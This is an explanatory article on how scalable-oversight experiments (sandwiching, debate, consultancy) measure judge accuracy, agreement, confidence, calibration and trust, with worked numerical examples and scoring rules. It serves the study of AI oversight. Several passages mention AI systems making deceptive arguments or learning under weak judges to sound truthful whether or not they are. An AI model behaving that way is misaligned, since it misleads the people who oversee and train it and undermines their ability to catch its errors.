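# Self-reported confidence and decision accuracy as outcome measures in oversight experiments

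## What an oversight experiment is and what it can measure

An oversight experiment tests whether a procedure helps a person, or a weaker AI, to judge the work of a more capable AI system. Typically, a judge gets a hard question, hears from the AI in a prescribed way and gives a verdict, which the experimenter compares with a correct answer the judge never saw. These experiments are part of the study of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task calls for. Researchers can measure how often the judge's verdicts are right, how often they match the AI's answers, or how much trust and confidence the judge reports. A procedure can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

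Checking someone's work is fairly easy when the checker could have done it or can at least recognise a good result. Both conditions are harder to meet with language models. The models draw on more text than any person could read, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) expect their subtle mistakes, deceptive arguments and selective use of evidence to become harder to spot as they improve. People also now ask AI for whole pieces of software in ordinary language, and the result is often too large and complex for them to check efficiently. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) call this problem the verification gap and attribute it to limited attention as well as limited expertise.

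An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure meant to narrow that gap. It specifies what the judge sees, who argues for what, how many rounds the exchange lasts and when the judge must decide.

### The parts of an experiment

If nobody can check the AI's answer, nobody can tell whether an oversight protocol worked. Experimenters therefore simulate this situation with questions whose answers they know but the judges don't.

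The best-known kind of oversight experiment is sandwiching, which was an untested proposal until Bowman and colleagues put it into practice. The AI is more capable than a group of non-experts at some task but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the AI to do the task, which they could not do reliably by themselves, without any help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then mark the result. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training who try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The non-experts are in the position that everyone may be in with a more capable AI, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

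Live experts are expensive, so in their own experiment Bowman and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions with answers already on file. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The answer on file is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and the judge can't see. Sandwiching also works for tasks without a single right answer. For example, Zhou and colleagues had a model write the requirements for a website and scored the document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met.

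The judge has to be at a real disadvantage, which experimenters create in several ways. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not, except for short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges, standing in for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both weaker models and members of the public, and chose scientific and technological developments that few people outside the field have heard of. The kind of disadvantage matters because a judge without the text needs someone to quote the right passage, while a less skilled judge may misread that passage even with the whole text open.

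The last part is a comparison condition, in which judges answer the same kind of question without the protocol, either alone or with a simpler form of AI help. Without this comparison, a score of 80% could reflect a good protocol or easy questions.

### Debate and consultancy

Most experiments on oversight use one of a few protocols. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by making claims that withstand criticism, and the judge can follow the criticism without having mastered the subject. The details vary considerably between experiments. Michael and colleagues let the judge question the debaters and choose when to stop, with a small points penalty for every extra round. Kenton and colleagues had judges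 read a finished transcript, three rounds long by default. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, so that neither gained from going second.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI, the consultant, and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate. In their version, now called assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time. They chose this split partly to imitate a bad case of ordinary AI training, in which a model argues well for something false and the person rating it cannot tell. It also gives the judge the same starting odds as a debate between one right and one wrong answer, so the two protocols' scores are comparable. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate.

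In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, which is much closer to how people use an AI assistant. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time when the consultant's answer is assigned, but as often as the AI is when the consultancy is open, which may be very often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the term first had a narrower use, referring to a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible, while they and Kenton and colleagues apply it to models without that training.

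Any of these protocols can let a false claim through in two ways: the check itself may pass the claim, or the person may carry out a sound check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats these as separate error rates. A mathematical argument can bound the first rate, but measuring the second requires having people follow the procedure and counting their errors.

### One trial from start to finish

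In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), a judge reads a factual claim about COVID-19, for instance that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Before the debate, the judge marks the claim true or false and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Two AI debaters then argue opposite sides and can cite reference sources. In each of three rounds, the debaters speak one after the other, and then the judge can question either side, flag a problem or ask for clarification. After the final round, the judge marks the claim true or false again, gives a new confidence rating and writes a justification. A session takes about eleven minutes on average.

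Studies of AI advice follow nearly the same sequence, with a recommendation in place of the argument. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), for example, participants made a prediction and stated their confidence, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. To measure trust as well, researchers add a questionnaire about the AI system, either after each case or after the whole series. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists trust among the subjective measures that such studies commonly collect, along with ratings of usefulness, mental demand and how well the user understood the advice.

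Carro and colleagues record the judge's answer before the debate because a correct verdict afterward could come from the debate or from something the judge already knew. Kenton and colleagues address the same problem with a separate condition in which the judge answers without help. Comparing the conditions gives the average effect of the protocol but cannot show which judges changed their minds, or in which direction.

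Experiments can also record a person's first answer before they know the AI's view, but Recchia and colleagues point out that real overseers will often see the AI's output before they begin, or have a fair idea of it. These overseers may also assume that the system is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

The same number can mean different things on different confidence scales. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 on which 0 means "not at all confident". *Are You Really Sure?* used a slider from 50% to 100% and told participants that anyone less than 50% sure of a two-way choice might want to switch to the other option. Michael and colleagues had judges divide their belief between the two answers, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. Someone who is purely guessing should choose 50% on the slider but could reasonably enter 0 on Carro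 and colleagues' scale. Researchers can compare a rating directly with the share of correct verdicts only if the rating is a probability.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-report

After a trial like this, the researcher has two verdicts, two confidence ratings, the AI's answer, the ground truth and perhaps a questionnaire. These provide three types of outcome.

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the ground truth. The agreement rate is the share of verdicts that match the AI's answer, right or wrong. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires no ground truth, but for the same reason it can't distinguish good judgment from obedience. Raees and Papangelis describe a companion measure, the switch fraction, which counts how often people change their first answer after they see the advice. This leaves out cases where the judge already agreed with the AI, but it doesn't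 measure whether the changes were for the better.

The design of Recchia and colleagues' first study shows how much agreement rate and accuracy can differ. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly three. A participant who copied the AI every time would have an agreement rate of 100% and an accuracy of 75%. That accuracy looks respectable, even though the participant has done no oversight. Only the question the AI got wrong reveals this. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answer over-reliance, and a study with very few AI-wrong cases provides little evidence about whether a protocol catches errors.

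A self-report is anything the judge says about their own state of mind. People mix up three kinds of self-report, partly because they use "trust" and "confidence" for all three in everyday language.

| Self-report | A question that would elicit it | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | How far do you trust this AI? | The AI's record over many cases |
| Confidence in the AI's answer | How likely is it that the AI is right on this question? | Whether the AI's answer to this question is correct |
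| Confidence in one's own verdict | How likely is it that your answer is right? | Whether the judge's verdict on this question is correct |

Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can see case by case. The two can easily differ. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of it because it tends to agree with them. A trust rating therefore can't show whether a judge accepted a particular answer, since a judge can trust an AI a great deal and still reject its answer to the current question.

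In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) define self-confidence as the probability that a person assigns to their own answer being correct. They distinguish it from the confidence figure that many AI systems display next to a prediction. That figure comes from the AI and is not a self-report by the judge, though it may well influence the judge's own confidence.

Confidence in the AI's answer is the easiest of the three to misinterpret. When the judge adopts the AI's answer, it should equal confidence in the verdict. When the judge rejects the AI's answer on a two-choice question, the two confidences should add up to 100%, so a judge who is 80% sure of the verdict gives the AI a 20% chance of being right. Recchia and colleagues used this in their first study to calculate, from one stated probability, how strongly participants believed the correct answer and how strongly they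 believed the AI's. In their second study, participants read long answers written by a model, could research them online, and reported how confident they were in the system's answers. Higher confidence here means that people believe the AI more, so on questions the AI got wrong, it means their beliefs are less accurate.

### Why the choice of outcome matters

Once developers adopt an oversight protocol, they most commonly use its verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce what the second one scores highly. Michael and colleagues point out that when the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this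 step directly by using a weaker judge's verdict on a stronger model's answer as the reward label, so every wrong verdict becomes a wrong training signal.

Another use is deciding whether to approve a system. Recchia and colleagues mention the question of whether a particular system can be trusted with a particular class of task. An overseer who gets that wrong may release a system that fails where nobody is checking.

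The judge's confidence still matters, because overseers have to know when to act on a verdict and when to look again. Bowman and colleagues accordingly ask that the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment reach *justified* confidence in their results. A questionnaire cannot show whether confidence is justified. If a developer adopts a protocol because it made judges feel surer, although their accuracy stayed the same, there will be as many wrong verdicts as before, and fewer of them will be marked as doubtful. A judge who was 55% sure of a mistaken verdict might have asked for a second opinion or left the case out of the training data, but a judge who was 90% sure would have done neither.

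## Computing accuracy, agreement and calibration from the same judgments

In a hypothetical experiment, an AI answers 400 yes/no questions, 300 of them correctly. One group of judges reviews all 400 answers under protocol X, and another group reviews them under protocol Y. Judges either accept or reject each answer. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting a wrong answer is equivalent to giving the right one.

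| | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 285 | 264 |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 15 | 36 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 85 | 50 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 15 | 50 |

### Agreement and accuracy

The X judges accept 285 + 85 = 370 of the 400 answers, an agreement rate of 92.5%. The Y judges accept 264 + 50 = 314, or 78.5%. A verdict is accurate if the judge accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. The X judges manage this 285 + 15 = 300 times, which is 75%, and the Y judges 264 + 50 = 314 times, which is 78.5%. So X has the higher agreement rate and Y the higher accuracy. (Y's two figures match only because the Y judges accept exactly half of the wrong answers.)

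The X judges would also have scored 75% by accepting every answer unread. They rejected 30 answers, but 15 of those were correct, so the rejections produced no net gain in accuracy.

The general formulas need three quantities. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its correct answers that judges accept, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Here *a* is 0.75. Under X, *h* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.85, and under Y they are 0.88 and 0.50. Then:

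agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*

accuracy = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

The formulas differ only in the term for cases where the AI is wrong. Subtracting accuracy from the agreement rate gives (1 − *a*)(2*f* − 1), so the agreement rate is higher whenever judges accept more than half of the AI's wrong answers. For X the difference is 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5 percentage points. On questions with more than two options, the accuracy formula gives only an upper limit, because a judge can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

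The agreement rate limits accuracy to a range. The X judges reject only 30 answers, so their accuracy must be between 67.5% (if all 30 were correct) and 82.5% (if all 30 were wrong, with 70 other errors getting through). The Y judges reject 86 answers, so their range is much wider, from 53.5% to 96.5%. A judge who accepted the same number of answers at random would score on average about 71% at X's agreement rate and 64% at Y's. The X judges beat this by less than 4 points and the Y judges by more than 14.

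Many studies report enough figures for a reader to work out some of this. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report accuracy, 13 report over-reliance, which corresponds to *f*, and eight report the agreement rate. These 22 probably report more of these figures than the average study does, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

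### How the AI's error rate changes the comparison

Suppose the same judges, with the same habits of accepting and rejecting, had worked with a better or a worse AI. Keeping *h* and *f* fixed and changing only *a* gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Agreement, X | Agreement, Y | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
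| 90% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 84.2% |

Compared with X, Y misjudges 7 more of every 100 correct AI answers but catches 35 more of every 100 wrong ones, so their ranking depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI is right half the time, Y leads by 14 points, which most readers would call a large difference. At 75%, the lead shrinks to 3.5 points, which could easily be chance in a small study. The two are even when the AI is right five times out of six, and at 90% X is ahead.

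Real judges would probably not keep *h* and *f* fixed. They may become more suspicious if they keep finding mistakes, or stop looking if they find none. The table therefore shows the effect of the error rate alone, and is a poor forecast of what the same people would do with another AI.

One remedy is to score the correct and the wrong answers separately and average the two results. This is balanced accuracy, (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2, which is 55% for X and 69% for Y whatever the AI's error rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges of language model output, and show how ordinary accuracy can mislead. In their example, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. The first judge finds 63 of the violations and the second finds 47. The second has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raises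 fewer false alarms and most of the responses are harmless. Balanced accuracy favours the first judge, 81% to 75%. An experiment in which the AI is right exactly half the time, as in assigned consultancy, needs no such adjustment, because accuracy and balanced accuracy are then equal.

Collot and colleagues have another reason for their choice, which also explains why acceptance rates are a poor way to compare AI systems. Suppose a developer has no ground truth and estimates an AI's accuracy by the share of its answers that judges accept. That share is *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*, the same as the agreement rate. If one AI is 10 points more accurate than another, the estimates will differ by only (*h* − *f*) × 10 points, which is one point with X judges (*h* − *f* = 0.10) and 3.8 points with Y judges (*h* − *f* = 0.38). The quantity *h* − *f* is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced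 accuracy is a rescaled version of it. In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a set of models in 75% of contests, against 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. The simulation drew judges' error rates at random from the full range of 0 to 1, so many judges were worse than guessing, and the advantage among plausible judges could be larger or smaller.

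Balanced accuracy doesn't settle which protocol a developer should adopt, though. If the AI is right 90% of the time, X produces fewer wrong verdicts than Y. Out of 1,000 answers, the X judges would accept 85 wrong ones and reject 45 correct ones, while the Y judges would accept 50 wrong ones and reject 108 correct ones. Y prevents 35 wrong acceptances but adds 63 wrong rejections, so it is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That seems likely for most uses of oversight, but it depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

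### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

Y's judges accept fewer wrong answers than X's. They might be better at recognising errors, or they might reject more answers, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

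The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of how sound it is. Correct answers look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The judge accepts whatever looks sounder than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas in a form that suits AI advice:

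*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% has a *z* of 0, and 84% has a *z* of about 1. For X, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.85) is 1.036, so *d′* is about 0.61. For Y, *z*(0.88) is 1.175 and *z*(0.50) is 0, so *d′* is 1.175, nearly twice as high. The criterion *c* is −1.34 for X and −0.59 for Y. A negative *c* means that the judge leans towards accepting. Both groups lean that way, but Y's judges do so much less, and their higher *d′* means they are also better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

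A protocol can easily reduce over-reliance without improving discrimination. Suppose the experimenter sternly warns the X judges that the AI makes many mistakes, and they now accept only 219 of its correct answers and 50 of its wrong ones. They catch as many errors as the Y judges, so the warning would look successful if over-reliance were the only measure. But they also reject 81 correct answers, while the Y judges reject 36. Their accuracy has fallen from 75% to 67%, and *d′* is still 0.61. The warning raised the judges' cut-off for accepting any answer but did not help them tell wrong answers from correct ones.

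Balanced accuracy would not have shown this. It rises from 55% to 61.5% after the warning, because the X judges' original cut-off was so lenient that almost any tightening helps when correct and wrong answers count equally. Balanced accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, but it still depends on how readily the judge accepts answers. *d′* depends on neither, as long as the theory's assumptions hold, including that the impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out.

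Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in AI judges. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account, in varying detail, of how carefully the recommending assistant had checked its work. The judges went on rejecting practically every wrong recommendation and began to reject more of the correct ones, although the worry had been that a long, confident account would lead them to accept mistakes. In the half of the experiment where the reviews did not show which restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while *d′* rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have looked for a more capable judge, when the problem was that the judges now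 required too much proof.

There is good evidence that the criterion shifted, but it is harder to say whether sensitivity stayed exactly the same, because the judges caught 99% or more of the errors and *z* grows without limit as a proportion approaches 100%. Researchers have to adjust such extreme rates before computing *d′*. A common method is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. A judge who accepts 10 correct answers out of 10 then has a rate of 10.5/11, or 95%. When a rate is this close to its limit, the size of *d′* depends largely on the adjustment. Chen and colleagues' judges could also always see the review that exposed the mistake, and a detailed account might do more harm where the error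 is hidden.

The sign of *c* can't be compared directly across studies that define a hit differently. Chen and colleagues count the rejection of an error as a hit, so a more negative *c* in their results means a more suspicious judge. In Berger and colleagues' results it means a more accepting judge, because they count the acceptance of a correct answer as a hit.

### Counting only the disagreements

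The choice of cases also affects these figures. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the switch fraction and several other measures cover only the cases where the judge's first answer differed from the AI's. Among these, accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of such cases that end in a correct verdict. Relative AI reliance is how often judges switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

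Berger and colleagues also define their acceptance rates this way. They combined ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, people took its advice 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they accepted 20% of the wrong advice. Those averages give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6. The positive *c* means that people leaned towards keeping their own answers, which is consistent with Berger and colleagues' conclusion that people take too little advice.

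Including the cases where people agreed with the AI from the start changes the results considerably. The AI was right in 77% of all cases and wrong in 23%. It was right and disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases, and wrong and disagreed in 13%. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they accept about 82% of its correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones. This puts *c* at about −0.5, which indicates a bias toward accepting. Both calculations use the same people and judgments. The first measures how people respond when the AI contradicts them, so it is the better guide to how advice affects them. The second measures how many of the AI's errors survive the whole procedure, including errors the person would have made anyway, which is what an overseer usually needs to know.

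In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also work with disagreements between the person and the AI. They measure how many points of performance people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how many they lose by following it on the wrong cases. Their lower reference score is what the better of the person and the AI would score alone. Their upper reference score is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing between the two answers on each case, using all the available information. They then compute a third score, for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.

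Suppose the lower reference is 75%, the upper is 85%, the constrained ideal scores 82% and the real judges score 76%. Combining person and AI could have gained 10 points. The judges lost 3 of them by following the AI at the wrong rate, and 6 by following it on the wrong cases. Telling them to rely on the AI more, or less, could recover at most the 3. To recover the other 6, they would need help seeing which answers are wrong. The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to calculate in practice because an experimenter has to estimate how likely the person and the AI are to be right on each kind of case, and a small study may not have enough data for that.

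### Overconfidence and the Brier score

Suppose that the judges also say how likely each verdict is to be right, and that every X judge always says 88% and every Y judge always says 74%. Real judges would vary, but uniform answers keep the arithmetic simple. X's verdicts are right 75% of the time and Y's 78.5%, so the X judges are overconfident by 13 points and the Y judges are underconfident by 4.5 points. A study that reported only average confidence would put X ahead by 14 points.

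The average gap between confidence and accuracy hides most of the overconfidence on cases where the AI is wrong. On those cases, the X judges are right 15% of the time but report 88% confidence, a gap of 73 points. The Y judges are right 50% of the time and report 74% confidence, a gap of 24 points. Both groups are underconfident when the AI is right, which pulls the average towards zero.

The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number. For each verdict, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all verdicts, so lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. An X judge has a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144 for each right verdict and 0.88² = 0.7744 for each wrong one:

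X: 0.75 × 0.0144 + 0.25 × 0.7744 ≈ 0.204

Y: 0.785 × 0.0676 + 0.215 × 0.5476 ≈ 0.171

Y has the better score, partly because its judges are more accurate and partly because their confidence is closer to their actual accuracy. When everyone gives the same confidence, the score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), plus the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. For X that is 0.1875 + 0.0169, and for Y it is 0.1688 + 0.0020. Slightly more than half of Y's advantage comes from accuracy. Even if the X judges had been perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 75%, they would have scored worse than Y.

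The Brier score therefore depends on the AI's error rate, as accuracy does. If both groups judge the AI that is right 90% of the time, with the same confidence as before, the X judges are right 87% of the time, very close to the 88% they claim, and their score is 0.113. The Y judges are right 84.2% of the time, still say 74%, and score 0.143. The X judges are no better at spotting errors than before, and still accept 85% of them. They look well calibrated because their confidence is high and the AI is usually right. In at least one real experiment, the more deferential group did get the better Brier score.

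### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of a judge's confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates good calibration with a person who is correct on 75% of the answers to which they give 75% confidence. To check calibration at every confidence level, the researcher groups the verdicts by stated confidence and draws a calibration curve, which plots the share of correct verdicts in each group against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The X judges produce a single point, at 88% confidence and 75% accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It is 0.13 for X and 0.045 for Y, and it does not show whether the judge was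 overconfident or underconfident.

Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. Researchers can measure it by choosing a cut-off, say 80%, and finding the share of right verdicts and the share of wrong verdicts with confidence above it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that plotting one share against the other for every cut-off on the scale produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it runs from 0 to 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the area more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half.

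With constant confidence every comparison is a tie, so the area is 0.5 for both X and Y, which is also the expected area for random confidence. If the Y judges had always reported 78.5% confidence, they would have been perfectly calibrated on average, but their confidence would still have been no use for finding errors, because it would have been the same for their 86 wrong verdicts as for their 314 right ones. A supervisor with time to recheck 200 verdicts would have to choose them at random and could expect to find 43 of the mistakes.

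Suppose instead that the Y judges report 95% confidence in half of their verdicts, with 190 right and 10 wrong, and 62% in the other half, with 124 right and 76 wrong. Their accuracy is still 78.5%, and they are perfectly calibrated at both levels. The area under the curve is now 0.74, and the Brier score improves to 0.142. A supervisor who rechecks the 200 verdicts given at 62% will find 76 of the 86 mistakes.

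If the same judges exaggerate, saying 99% where they said 95% and 90% where they said 62%, they are overconfident by 16 points on average and their Brier score worsens to 0.182. That is worse than the score they got by saying 74% for every case, when their confidence could not separate correct verdicts from mistakes. But the area is still 0.74, because exaggerating did not change the order of the verdicts by confidence. The supervisor would recheck the same 200 cases and find the same 76 mistakes.

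An experimenter with enough past cases can repair this sort of miscalibration by treating a stated 99% as 95% and a stated 90% as 62%, but no relabelling could have repaired the constant 74%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025, not Chen and colleagues' paper with the same main title) similarly reports that rescaling an AI system's confidence can often fix calibration afterwards, but that better discrimination usually takes changes to the model or its training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* shows that such training can work. All of the models trained to recognise what they know had areas of about 0.75 afterwards, including one that had started at 0.60.

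Real systems can rank differently on calibration and area under the curve. *System Switch* (2026) tested several models on 600 questions about commands to see when a fast model should hand over to a slower one. Among the models not specially trained for the task, the two best calibrated ranked only in the middle by area under the curve. Another model, Laya, was badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.29, but still had an area under the curve of 0.77.

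Laya's area fell to 0.65 when the comparison covered only questions whose correct answers belonged to the same category. Some of its apparent self-knowledge was therefore an ability to tell easy kinds of question from hard ones. The same can happen with human judges who accept or reject answers. The Y judges are right in 84% of their acceptances (264 of 314) but only 58% of their rejections (50 of 86). A judge who reported 84% confidence in every acceptance and 58% in every rejection would be well calibrated and have an area of 0.63, without being able to tell which acceptances were wrong. The area among acceptances alone is more useful for finding wrong answers that were accepted, and for this judge it is 0.5.

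Near-constant confidence also occurs in practice. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of Chen and colleagues' five AI judges, averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so no confidence cut-off could separate the two. Another judge, Gemma 3 27B, was almost 16 points less confident in its wrongful rejections than in its correct acceptances, which would give a supervisor at least some basis for deciding which judgments to check.

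Areas under the curve are hard to compare between protocols, because judges can more easily be appropriately sure or unsure of their verdicts when the questions are easy. Some researchers therefore compute meta-*d′*, the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the judge's pattern of confidence ratings, and divide it by the judge's actual *d′*. A ratio of 1 means that the judge's confidence ratings draw on all the information that went into the verdicts. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports the Brier score and calibration error for calibration, the area under the curve as its main measure of discrimination, and this ratio as an exploratory measure. Other studies could sensibly report the same set, because a single score would not show whether calibration or discrimination had changed.

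### Paying judges to report their confidence honestly

These measures all assume that judges say what they believe, but many experiments give them little reason to. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), for example, people planned events with optional AI help and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The most complete plan for each event won $10, so a careless rating did not affect anyone's chance of winning. Paying for accurate verdicts also gives judges no financial reason to rate their confidence carefully, and paying for agreement with the AI rewards copying.

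Paying judges according to a proper scoring rule encourages them to report their confidence honestly, because under such a rule they expect the best score when they report their true belief. The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a judge believes that a verdict has probability *p* of being right and reports *q*. The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The judge can't change the first term after reaching a verdict. The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as the judge overstates or understates their confidence.

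Some rules that look just as fair fail this test. One such rule pays a judge $1 per case, minus $1 times the absolute, rather than squared, difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A judge who is 74% sure expects about 62 cents for saying so and 74 cents for claiming to be 100% sure. Anyone who is more than 50% sure therefore maximizes expected pay by claiming certainty, and the experimenter would find severe overconfidence caused by the payment rule. With the squared difference, the same judge expects about 81 cents for reporting honestly and 74 cents for claiming certainty.

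The Brier rule penalizes small distortions only slightly. Saying 88% when one believes 74% costs an expected 2 cents on the dollar, which may not be enough to make a tired participant think. The logarithmic rule, which scores a judge by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more. A judge who claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so experimenters who pay by this rule have to forbid answers of 0% and 100% or limit the loss.

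Even a proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest reports, depending on how the money is paid out. If only the judge with the best score wins a prize, judges have a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities, because cautious, honest reports will rarely come first. Judges who dislike risk may shift their reports towards 50%, which under the Brier rule pays 75 cents whatever happens. Judges also have to understand the rule, or at least believe the experimenter who tells them that honest reporting pays best.

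A proper scoring rule ensures only that judges do best by reporting what they believe, so a judge who thinks every verdict has a 78.5% chance of being right should report 78.5% all 400 times. The Brier rule also rewards judges who can tell their more reliable verdicts from their less reliable ones, but the reward may be small. In the example, the Y judges who separated the doubtful half from the rest had an average penalty of 0.142, compared with 0.169 for a constant 78.5%. With a dollar at stake on each case, that is a difference of less than 3 cents per case. If the experimenter mainly wants to know which verdicts to recheck, it may be worth increasing the amount at stake.

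## AI advice: what studies measure and how well trust predicts performance

Experiments on oversight protocols are recent, but researchers have studied how people use advice from AI systems for about twenty years. In a typical study, a person gets a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and makes the final decision. The results do not carry over directly to debate, because nobody argues the other side, but they show how often researchers rely on people's opinions of an AI and how well those opinions match the decisions the same people make.

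### What researchers choose to measure

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers that report a result about people's trust in an AI system. Of the 66 papers with quantitative measures, 56 used a questionnaire and 25 recorded what participants did. Most of those 25 counted how often participants followed the AI's recommendations, and three counted how often participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Only four papers separated correct recommendations from wrong ones. In the rest, a participant who followed every recommendation would have counted as highly trusting, even if the recommendations were wrong.

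The 22 more recent studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are very different. Sixteen report accuracy, eight report how often people switched answers, and ten report how often people moved from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Trust ratings are less common. Five studies used a trust-in-automation questionnaire, and four used another rating of perceived trust. Even so, 20 of the 22 collected at least one kind of self-report, most often confidence.

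Much of this difference comes from how the reviewers chose their papers. Vereschak and colleagues included only papers that reported a result about trust, while Raees and Papangelis included only those that objectively measured whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Neither set of counts describes the whole field. The earlier survey, by Vereschak and colleagues, does show that a study whose stated subject is trust will probably measure it with a questionnaire and probably won't check whether the trust was deserved.

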